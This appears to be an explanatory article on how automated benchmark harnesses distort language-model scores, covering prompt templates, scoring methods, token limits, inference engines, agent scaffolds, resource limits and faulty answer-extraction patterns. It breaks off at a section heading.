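# Threats to validity in automated language-model testing: unexpected responses, excluded questions and manual checks

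## What does an automated test harness do, and what can make its results invalid?

Researchers find out what a language model can do mostly by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and counting its successes. Such a set, together with its scoring rule, is called a benchmark. The larger benchmarks hold thousands of questions, and hardly anyone runs them by hand. Instead, a program called a test harness, or evaluation harness, builds each prompt, sends it to the model, stores the response, finds the answer in it, compares that answer with a reference and computes a score. The published score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed. A harness artefact is a result that comes from the harness, its settings or its environment rather than from the model's ability or disposition.

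The difficulty became public in 2023. Meta had released LLaMA, a family of language models, with a paper that gave their scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, kept a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and there the LLaMA models did much worse than in Meta's paper. To find out why, its staff ran the same models through three programs for MMLU: the original code from the Berkeley team that devised the test, Stanford's HELM, and the harness of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, on which the leaderboard relied. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the scores, here in per cent for five of the eight models:

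| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Every column used the same LLaMA-65B weights (the numbers that training fixes and that determine what the model does), yet the scores from HELM and the EleutherAI harness differ by 14.9 points. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes the same case but attributes the 63.7 to the Berkeley code, while the table lists it under HELM. This mistake is easy to make when scores circulate without the name of the program that produced them.

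No single correction factor would correct the scores in the right-hand column, because the differences vary by model. LLaMA-7B's score barely changes, GPT-NeoX-20B's rises by seven points, and Falcon-40B moves from third place to first. Someone choosing a model from the leaderboard would have chosen differently if it had used the Berkeley code.

Small differences in wording may have accounted for some of this. The EleutherAI harness left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM looked at what the model would write next, and the EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. The EleutherAI harness may also have had a bug. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the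 leaderboard's discussion page, a user reported that the version in use split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) incorrectly, and that a later version would raise the LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average.

EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard, but the general problem persisted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists an outside team's score of 65.22% for Google's Gemini, while Google's own paper reported 71.8%. It also argues that developers publish too little about their prompts for others to reproduce the test. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still reports that such choices can change which model ranks best.

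### One question on its way through the harness

MMLU contains an item (one question with its reference answer) on how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are: (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only in the presence of insulin, (C) through hexokinase, or (D) through a different kind of transporter. The right answer is A.

The harness first puts the item into a template, a fixed frame of words with gaps for the question and the options. For MMLU, the frame usually begins with five solved examples, which show the model the expected form of reply, and ends with "Answer:". The harness then calls the model, sending the finished prompt and settings such as the maximum reply length and how random the choice of words should be. The model splits the prompt into tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write a reply, it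 picks one token, appends it, and repeats the computation until it reaches a stopping condition.

Suppose the model replies that the answer is A, because GLUT4 carries glucose across the membrane. The harness should store this reply in full. The EleutherAI program can save every output with its score, so that a researcher can later inspect or rescore the run without repeating it. The harness must then extract the final answer, here the letter A, from the longer text, commonly with a regular expression, which is a search pattern for strings of characters. A pattern that accepts the first free-standing capital from A to D works on this reply. But if a reply opens with "A common mistake is to choose B", the pattern returns A regardless of the model's conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) traces errors of 32 to 41 percentage points to a single extraction pattern.

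The grader then checks whether the extracted answer is correct. For the glucose item, it compares the extracted letter with the correct one and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming task, the grader may be a set of test programs, and for an essay it may be another language model, called a judge model.

Finally, the harness averages the results, either over all questions or by scoring each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaging those scores. Suppose a model gets 90% right on a subject with 100 questions and 50% right on one with 900. Its average is 54% by question and 70% by subject. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the EleutherAI harness, report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the choice changes MMLU scores by several points. The official MMLU code averages by question. Either average also depends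 on whether crashed runs count towards the number of items or runs the harness divides by. Masters and colleagues audited 50 code repositories and found none that reported the number of failed runs beside the score.

### Probabilities or text

A harness gets a model's answer either by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the given options or by extracting the answer from text the model writes.

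To compare probabilities, the harness appends each option in turn to the prompt. If x is the prompt and the option y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ, then

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

and the option with the highest total is the model's answer. Extraction drops out, because every item yields exactly one of the four options.

Summing log-probabilities tends to favor shorter options, because each extra token adds a negative number (or at best zero) to the sum. An option of three tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.125, so it scores lower than a one-token option with probability 0.2. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens reverses the result, since 0.5 per token is more than 0.2. Biderman and colleagues also describe dividing by the length in bytes, which does not depend on how a given model splits text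 into tokens. All of these methods are defensible, but they can select different answers to the same question.

Scoring the text a model generates is closer to how people use a model than comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, and it can be stricter. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that assigns the correct letter a higher probability than the other three, but assigns the word "Zygote" a higher probability still. The Berkeley code compares only the four letters, so it awards the point. HELM takes the most probable continuation, which is "Zygote", so it awards nothing. One can describe this model as knowing the answer or as unable to give it, and its score depends on which description the scoring method assumes.

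Hugging Face's comparison does not show how much of the LLaMA gap came from scoring alone, because the prompts varied along with the scoring. A later experiment by Biderman and colleagues kept the MMLU prompt with its lettered options and changed only whether the harness scored the letters or, as in older versions of their program, the texts of the options. Mistral-7B got 58.6% by letter and 48.3% by text, and Mixtral-8x7B got 67.1% and 59.7%. Weaker models scored higher by text. Falcon-7B, for example, got 25.4% by letter, which is about what guessing yields, and 29.1% by text. Changing the scoring target can therefore move a capable model's score by ten points, in the same direction as in 2023, though these were other models and the prompts held no solved examples. After reading the outputs of GPT-NeoX-20B, which also scores at chance by letter, Biderman and colleagues conclude that the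 model fails at the answer format and can do better when the format changes.

Both methods have drawbacks. Using probabilities lets testers compare models that have not been trained to follow instructions, but restricting the choice to four letters gives a weak model help that it would not have in normal use. The choice of method often depends on practical limits. Many companies that sell access to their models reveal only some of the probabilities or none, so testers have only the text and must find a reliable way to extract the answer from it.

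A harness can score a good answer as wrong (a false failure) or a bad or unearned answer as right (a false pass). Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports false failures in the leaderboard's version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which cut replies off at a colon and so marked down wordy models. *Position* (2026) reports a false pass in a harness for AI agents on machine-learning tasks, which recorded every script failure as a success because two components interpreted a message differently.

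Let p be the share of items that the model really gets right, f the share of good answers that the harness fails, and g the share of bad answers that it passes. The reported score is then

s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

For a perfect model this gives 1 − f, so if f is 5%, no model can score above 95% by answering correctly. If p is 50% and f and g are both 10%, the reported score is also exactly 50%, even though one verdict in ten is wrong. This is a reason to check individual verdicts as well as totals.

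### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists classify the ways a measurement can fail to support a conclusion. The standard classification, from *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), distinguishes statistical conclusion validity, internal validity, construct validity and external validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell designed it for experiments, in which a researcher changes one thing and observes another. A benchmark run has no treatment group, but people mostly use it to compare models or versions of a model, and the four kinds of validity apply well enough to those comparisons.

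Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the claim that there is a difference, and how large it is. A harness threatens this validity when it treats repeated replies as independent evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this threat for psychological studies of language models. Suppose a harness asks a model 100 questions ten times each, and the model gets 70% right. With 100 independent answers, the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, is about 4.6 points. If the harness counts all 1,000 answers as independent, it reports 1.4 points. But if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other questions, so the standard error should still be 4.6 points and a four-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

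Internal validity concerns whether a difference between conditions comes from the AI system under study or from something else that varied along with it, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials with human participants. A harness can threaten internal validity if it requests a model by a general name and doesn't record the version behind that name. Providers update their models silently, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns. A tester who runs the old prompt in May and a new prompt in June may therefore credit the new prompt with a difference that a model update caused. Bit by Bit's *Validity*, part of a textbook on social research, describes a study of household electricity use in which the researchers worried that their assistants might misread the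 meters. They had a sample of meters read twice, and the two readings were nearly identical. In automated testing, the harness takes the measurements, and few people check them with a second reading.

Construct validity is how well a score represents what it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or medical knowledge. A grader that accepts answers only in one exact data format weakens construct validity, because the score then also depends on skill at formatting. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for such weaknesses. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, some or all of the tasks required a structured format. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These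 percentages are approximate because the reviewers sometimes disagreed. On 46 articles that two reviewers read, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model's command of the format separately, allowing it to retry, and validating any automatic answer extraction for accuracy and bias.

External validity is whether a result holds for other prompts, models and uses. A harness with a single hard-coded prompt template threatens it. Biderman and colleagues tested models on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, using two common prompt styles. When the prompt held only the question and the harness compared the probabilities of the answer texts, Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 10 points. When the prompt also listed the options and the harness compared the probabilities of their letters, the lead was 46 points. Mistral-7B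 led both times, but the size of a lead measured with one template partly reflects that template.

One fault can belong under several of these headings. If an extraction pattern misses a phrasing that one model often uses, that model's score no longer measures what it is meant to, and the comparison with another model is distorted too. The distinctions are useful for choosing a remedy. Adding questions reduces chance error, which helps with statistical conclusions, but it doesn't fix a faulty pattern. The pattern is as wrong on 10,000 items as on 100, and the narrower error bars make the wrong score look more trustworthy.

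### Fifty-seven harnesses and their issue reports

Individual bugs show that harnesses can go wrong but give little idea of which problems are common. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey so far of harnesses as software. The researchers started from a community list of machine-learning tools, added projects found by searching GitHub, and kept those with at least 500 stars (a rough sign of popularity) and recent activity. This left 57 harnesses, mostly for language models, with others for images, speech or robotics. The researchers then collected 19,638 issues, the public notes in which users report bugs, request features or ask questions. Two of them labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. The team adjusted a language model's instructions until it mostly agreed with those labels, then used it to sort the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560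 concerned running evaluations.

They derived five stages from the documentation. Provisioning covers installing the harness and setting up access. In Specification, the user connects the model, the test data and the reference answers or judge. The harness runs the model in Execution, scores each reply and computes totals in Assessment, and presents the results in Reporting. The glucose item's template belongs roughly to Specification, its model call to Execution, and its extraction, grading and averaging to Assessment.

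Most issues have little to do with wrong scores. The Specification stage alone accounts for 41.4% of them. The most common causes are missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal states (17.2%). Scoring errors, where the code runs but computes an incorrect result, cause 8.3% of issues. Of these errors, 54.3% occur in the Assessment stage, mostly in the scoring of single replies. They are the leading cause of issues in that stage, at 25.9%.

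The share of harness problems that affect the score, about one in twelve, is only a rough estimate. The total includes feature requests and complaints about manuals, and excluding them raises the share of scoring errors to about 15%. The sorting is also imprecise, since the language model's label for the cause differed from the agreed human label in about one in ten cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that they counted issues without weighting them by severity, so a typing error in a manual counts as much as a bug that spoils a year of published results. They also note that users who never manage to install a harness cannot notice a bad score.

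The most serious gap in the issue counts is that they include only problems somebody noticed. A failed installation is obvious, whereas a flawed scoring function returns a plausible number and no error message. Harnesses offer little help in noticing such errors. Of the 57 harnesses, 55 compute averages, but only 13 (22.8%) can attach a measure of uncertainty to a score, and five (8.8%) warn the user when a score has dropped between runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that without such functions a whole class of defects never reaches the issue tracker. The 8.3% therefore covers only the scoring errors that people caught and reported, and the number that nobody caught is unknown.

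Errors in the software that loads a model and answers requests to it can make a harness's results invalid, even if the harness's own code is correct. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the issue trackers of two widely used programs of this kind, vLLM and SGLang, and its diagnostic tool traced four new errors that the developers confirmed.

People usually discover a silent error in a harness because a score looks absurd. Zhao and colleagues describe a harness that gave a Llama model nearly perfect marks for summarising, until a user compared the marks with published results and found a bug in the metric. The user would have had no reason to check if the bug had only changed a score from 71% to 68%. A harness that works correctly can also produce suspicious scores. *Position* describes an agent harness whose scores stuck at 90.5% of the best known result. Its developers suspected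 their own code, but the cause turned out to be the language model, which kept choosing the same text-encoding component for its solutions, and solutions using that component could not score higher.

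## How do prompts, model access and computing resources change a score?

A score can be wrong because the prompt template does not suit the model. The prompt then goes to a program that runs the model, often on another company's computers. If the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools, a program called a scaffold supplies the tools and reports the result of each step back to the model. The agent's commands run on a machine with limited memory. A fault at any of these points can change a score by more than the usual gap between two competing models.

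### Templates, start tokens and delimiters

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. This format, called the chat template, differs between model families, but a harness may use a single format for all of them. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) describes an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For this test, EleutherAI's harness inserts the phrase "Let's think step by step", which helped older models reason before answering. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models reason between two markers of their own, which the harness's template does not accommodate.

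Using a model's own chat template does not always raise its score. When *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their templates, all six scored lower with them. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, also describes lower scores with templates for some models and tasks, and gives each model the higher of its two scores. This avoids penalizing a model for a mismatched format, but it can also inflate the score by favoring upward chance errors. If the template makes no difference and each score has an independent chance error of 3 points, the higher score is on average 1.7 points above the true value.

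Many models also expect a special start token at the beginning of every text. In the tests for *Ambient LLMs* (2026), the harness omitted this token by default, and the researchers had to switch it on because Llama-3.1-8B produces degenerate text without it. An extra start token does less visible harm. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, adds the token even to prompts that already contain it. Removing the second token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 8.34 points.

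A prompt with solved examples needs something to separate them, such as a line break. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. Between the best and worst symbols, MMLU scores differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and any of the models could rank first depending on the symbol. Scores for a Llama model almost nine times as large varied at least as much. GPT-4o's score ranged from 32.97% with a question mark to 78.59% with an at sign.

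A range across 30 delimiters depends heavily on the worst one. GPT-4o averaged 69.30% with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, and its score with the question mark was an outlier, about four standard deviations below the mean. Naming the delimiter in the prompt improved scores, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models date from 2024.

Recent reasoning models seem less sensitive to the prompt, at least on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of model developers, examined GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The popular programs for running this test all word the prompt differently, and they also differ in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. EleutherAI's harness uses 0 for models accessed over the internet, OpenAI's simple-evals uses 0.5, and the code OpenAI published with its open gpt-oss models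 uses 1.0. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

Six points on 198 questions is about 12 questions. For a single run at 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is 4.2 points, so a difference would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. This calculation is rough, because Epoch AI compared averages and a paired comparison on the same questions would be more sensitive. But Epoch AI saw scores vary within this range when it repeated the test with one unchanged implementation. The prompt could still have a small effect, because a test of this size cannot detect a difference of two or three points.

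A harness can also make a model look steadier than it is. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), one part of the program changed the format of the questions, but the part that computed the scores built its prompts separately. On the benchmarks TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of the format changes reached the scored prompt, so a test of robustness to format would have given any model a perfect result. On CrowS-Pairs, 83% of the changes did not reach it. Testers can catch this fault by saving the exact text the harness sends and comparing it across conditions.

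### Prompts and replies cut short

Every model has a context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once, and a harness may set a lower limit. If a prompt is too long, the software may drop part of it without warning. *IntentTwin* (2026) reports the effect of changing only this limit for a fine-tuned model that had to pick an action from a list of candidates in 992 cases. The model chose the exact action in 38.0% of cases with a limit of 256 tokens, 9.7% with 1,024 and 74.5% with 2,048, so raising the limit can lower the score. The figures come from one trained model and one random seed.

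Long prompts are often truncated. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on language models and computer security, found certain or likely truncation in 24 of them, and only 10 of those discussed it.

The limit on the length of the reply can do even more damage. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and changed nothing except the maximum number of tokens in a reply:

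| Maximum tokens | Correct answers (%) | Replies cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With a 256-token limit, the score could be mistaken for a mediocre model's, and only the share of truncated replies shows that it is wrong. Models that reason at length before answering need a much higher limit. With its reasoning mode on and the same limit, the same model used all its tokens on reasoning and never began an answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extraction rule found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

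Testers can run into token limits if they keep the default settings. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists default limits of 16 tokens for vLLM, 20 for Hugging Face's library and none for Ollama.

An agent can also fill its context window because of how it works. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientists' real requests, 224 of 1,602 runs ended at the context limit. Two of the three lowest-ranked systems reached it in 64.6% and 52.8% of their runs, and the top four in 3.9% or fewer. The difference came from how fast a model used up the space, for instance through repeated and failing tool calls, and not from the size of the window. The model with the smallest window, 262,144 tokens, ran out less often than one with 500,000. A tester who finds truncated runs therefore has to determine whether the limit was unreasonably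 low or the model used too much context for the task.

### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

Anyone can download an open model, but large ones need expensive hardware, so testers often pay a provider to run them. To measure how the choice of provider affects scores, Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on gpt-oss-120B (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 Instruct, varying only the provider. It averaged four runs, retried each question up to three times after an error, and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. Every model's score differed between providers, but some models' scores differed more than others.

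Some providers returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6, because they had received too many requests. Others returned empty replies or replies that broke off before the token limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras enforced lower token limits than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. The reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock correctly through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. A few replies ran past the ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it hit the limit. Epoch AI excluded providers whose token limits were too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond.

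Scoring errors as failures causes part of the spread. If 8% of requests still fail after the retries, a model that answers 75% of questions correctly gets 69%. Epoch AI chose this rule to show how providers complicate benchmarking. For the scores on its public website, it repeats failed requests until no errors remain, except in pathological cases. A careful tester can therefore remove the rate-limit errors, because the provider reports them. The ignored reasoning setting and the replies that break off early are harder to deal with, because the provider returns them as normal results.

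Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI has seen the same with other releases, whose early bugs disappear over time. Independent testers want to publish soon after a release, when these bugs are most common. Four runs are fewer than the 8 to 32 usual for this benchmark. OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

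The form of a request can change a score even on a developer's own servers. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, when testers use its newer interface instead of the older one that most companies imitate. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Connections to remote models also cause complaints. In the issue reports that Zhao and colleagues collected, they account for 48.5% of those about preparing a model.

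### The same weights in different software

A tester who runs a model locally instead of through a provider still has to choose the software that loads it, called an inference engine or backend. One user of EleutherAI's harness tested Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and got a score of 0.615 with vLLM and 0.070 with Hugging Face's library. Zhao and colleagues found this case in the harness's issue tracker and attribute the difference to incompatible rules for splitting text into tokens and for generating replies.

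Pape and colleagues ran five open models on four benchmarks with five inference engines, and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's library. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and had every engine pick the most probable token at each step, which should remove chance from the replies. The largest gap was for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.47% on GSM8K with Hugging Face's library and 61.87% with Ollama.

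Most of that gap came from hidden default settings. Ollama's extra start token lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared, and switching it off raised the score by 11.67 points. The penalty is a poor default for this test because worked arithmetic solutions have to repeat their numbers. Testers can correct both settings if they know about them.

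The remaining differences come from rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order in which an engine adds numbers slightly changes the total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can decide which one the model writes, which then affects the rest of the reply. Fast engines add in different orders to save time. One such technique, prefix caching, stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it. Turning it off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.54 points, or seven questions. Pape and colleagues did not find that rounding consistently raised or lowered scores, so a tester cannot correct for it.

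The 16.6-point difference is an extreme case. On GSM8K, three of the five models varied by less than half a point across all engines. Changing the engine left the order of the models unchanged in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA-Diamond, where one model led another by five questions with Hugging Face's library but trailed it by one with the engine LMDeploy. The engine therefore matters mainly for close comparisons and for models that depend on a setting it changes. Readers often cannot check which engine was used, because only 36% of 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code named it.

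Masoudian and colleagues estimated how much of the variation would remain if testers matched all their settings. They tested three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on six benchmarks in five software frameworks. The variance between frameworks (on scores from 0 to 1) was 0.00190 with each framework's own defaults and 0.00074 when every framework always picked the most probable token. About 39% of the variation under default settings would therefore remain with matched settings, and the rest comes from random sampling and mismatched defaults such as the 16-token limit. They warn that the two parts may interact, so the split is approximate.

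Besides rounding, the structural part includes prompt handling and engine bugs. LangChain, one of the five frameworks, used the same weights and engine as the baseline but handled the prompt differently, which shifted the scores of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.049 on average. Engine bugs can lower benchmark scores while the text stays fluent, which was the most common symptom (43.8%) among the silent errors that *Ekka* sorted by symptom.

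Software can produce a score for a model that never ran. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested whether small models could issue a valid tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a program. The program Ollama rejected the requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because its settings list these models as unable to use tools. After retrying, the harness stored a generic error message as if the model had written it, so a simple count gave both models 0%. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the text of the prompt instead, Gemma-3-4B made valid calls 100% of the time and Phi-3 38%. Another program, llama.cpp, accepted the original request with the same weights. The percentages are uncertain because they come from eight episodes per model, but the rejection happened every time.

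### The scaffold around an agent

When a model is tested as an agent, a small software fault can cause more errors in later steps. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b at first solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62% in OpenAI's documentation. The harness had parsed some of the model's tool calls incorrectly and given the model a false record of its actions, so the model spent its next steps repairing calls that had been correct. After the fix, the score was 64.64%.

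Scaffolds without bugs also produce different scores because they differ in their instructions, tools and ways of shortening a long history. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the part of an agent test's setup that influences scores most.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more cases in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where "harness" means the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a scaffold built for programming and 34% in a general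 one.

From such cases they argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters as much as the model or more. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H. The variance of B over many models and scaffolds has three parts:

Var(B) = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction.

Models can be compared by their average scores over all scaffolds, and scaffolds by their average scores over all models. The interaction measures how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model. If model A scores 60% in one scaffold and 70% in another, while model B scores 65% and 66%, B leads in the first scaffold and A leads in the second. Each ranking therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the models.

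The collected cases show that scaffolds can have large effects on scores, but they are weak evidence that scaffolds usually matter more than models. The cases come from leaderboards and company reports, which may favor striking differences. The comparison also depends on which scaffolds and models are included, because adding a poor scaffold increases the variance between scaffolds, just as adding a weak model increases the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment running every model in every scaffold could refute their claim.

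### Crashes and strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The limits of the computer an agent works on also affect what it can do. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and Anthropic's system had treated that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so a brief peak in memory use could shut down the agent's machine. The official leaderboard ran on a system that enforced these limits less strictly.

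Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment that followed. With the same Claude model, harness and tasks, it compared six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within chance variation |
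| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score hardly changed (p = 0.40) because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every crash avoided in this second stage had become a success, more than 2 points of the rise would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes this to strategies that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

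The two causes cannot be fully separated. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some models first install a standard set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory during the installation and the log records a crash. But the crash results from the model's choice of strategy, since other models implement the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. A tight limit favors agents that use few resources, while a loose one favors agents that make full use of the resources available. Either ability is reasonable to test if the report states the limit.

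The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Scores rose by 1.54 points when Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit for each task. It says the gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. Until testers report these settings, it advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards.

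### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

Every agent needs a scaffold, so a tester has to decide whether to give every model the same one. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as the simple mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. With a common scaffold, a difference in score cannot come from better tools or longer instructions, but it can still come from how well the scaffold fits each model. Zhang and colleagues object that every standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. Tang and Zheng saw this on a small scale when Llama-3.2 fell from 82% valid tool calls to 44% after they replaced its native format with the plain-text format that worked well for most Qwen models.

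Choosing the best scaffold for each model removes that handicap but rewards luck and effort, much as reporting the higher of two template scores does. A developer who tries twenty scaffolds on the test tasks and publishes the best result has partly fitted the scaffold to those tasks, and a competitor with less time for tuning will look weaker for that reason alone. Choosing the scaffold on a separate set of tasks before running the test, as Verma advises for token limits, would help. Zhang and colleagues would accept either a single disclosed scaffold or a full grid of models and scaffolds. The grid is more informative because it shows whether the ranking changes, but even six models in four scaffolds require 24 complete runs.

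A fixed scaffold is the fairer way to rank models, provided that none of the competing developers built it around their own model and that testers identify it in the ranking. But a fixed scaffold can understate what a model could do for a skilled user by ten points or more. Testers who want to measure that ability, for instance to learn whether a model could carry out a dangerous task, should use the strongest scaffold they can find.

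## How are correct answers scored as wrong, and wrong ones as right?

A mistake in extracting or grading an answer is easy to miss because the harness records a 0 or 1 whether or not that score is correct.

### One pattern and four replies

The right answer to the earlier MMLU item about glucose is A. A harness might look for the model's answer with the regular expression `Answer: ([A-D])`, which matches the word "Answer", a colon, a space and a capital letter from A to D. The square brackets list the characters allowed in that position, and the round brackets mark the part to keep. The program searches the reply from left to right and keeps the letter from the first match.

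| Reply | Extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "GLUT4 carries glucose across the membrane. Answer: A" | A | Correct verdict |
| "The correct option is (A)." | Nothing | False failure |
| "Answer: Diffusion through GLUT4, so option A" | D | False failure |
| "Answer: B. No, insulin is not strictly necessary. Answer: A" | B | False failure |

The pattern finds no match in "The correct option is (A)" because the reply does not contain the word "Answer". In the reply about diffusion, the pattern matches the D in "Diffusion". If D had been the right answer, the same match would have given the model a point for choosing A. Requiring a space, a full stop or the end of the text after the letter would prevent this error. To handle replies in which the model changes its answer, the harness could keep the last match instead of the first, but it would then wrongly extract B from a reply that ends with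 "a careless student would write Answer: B".

Testers often add patterns so that the harness can extract an answer from more replies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) used 18 patterns, which they fitted to a sample of replies and tried in a fixed order until one matched. Some of these accept a capital letter after the word "is", so they return B for "The tempting choice is B. I would pick A instead." Each added pattern therefore gives the harness another way to extract the wrong letter.

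### Free reasoning or a fixed format

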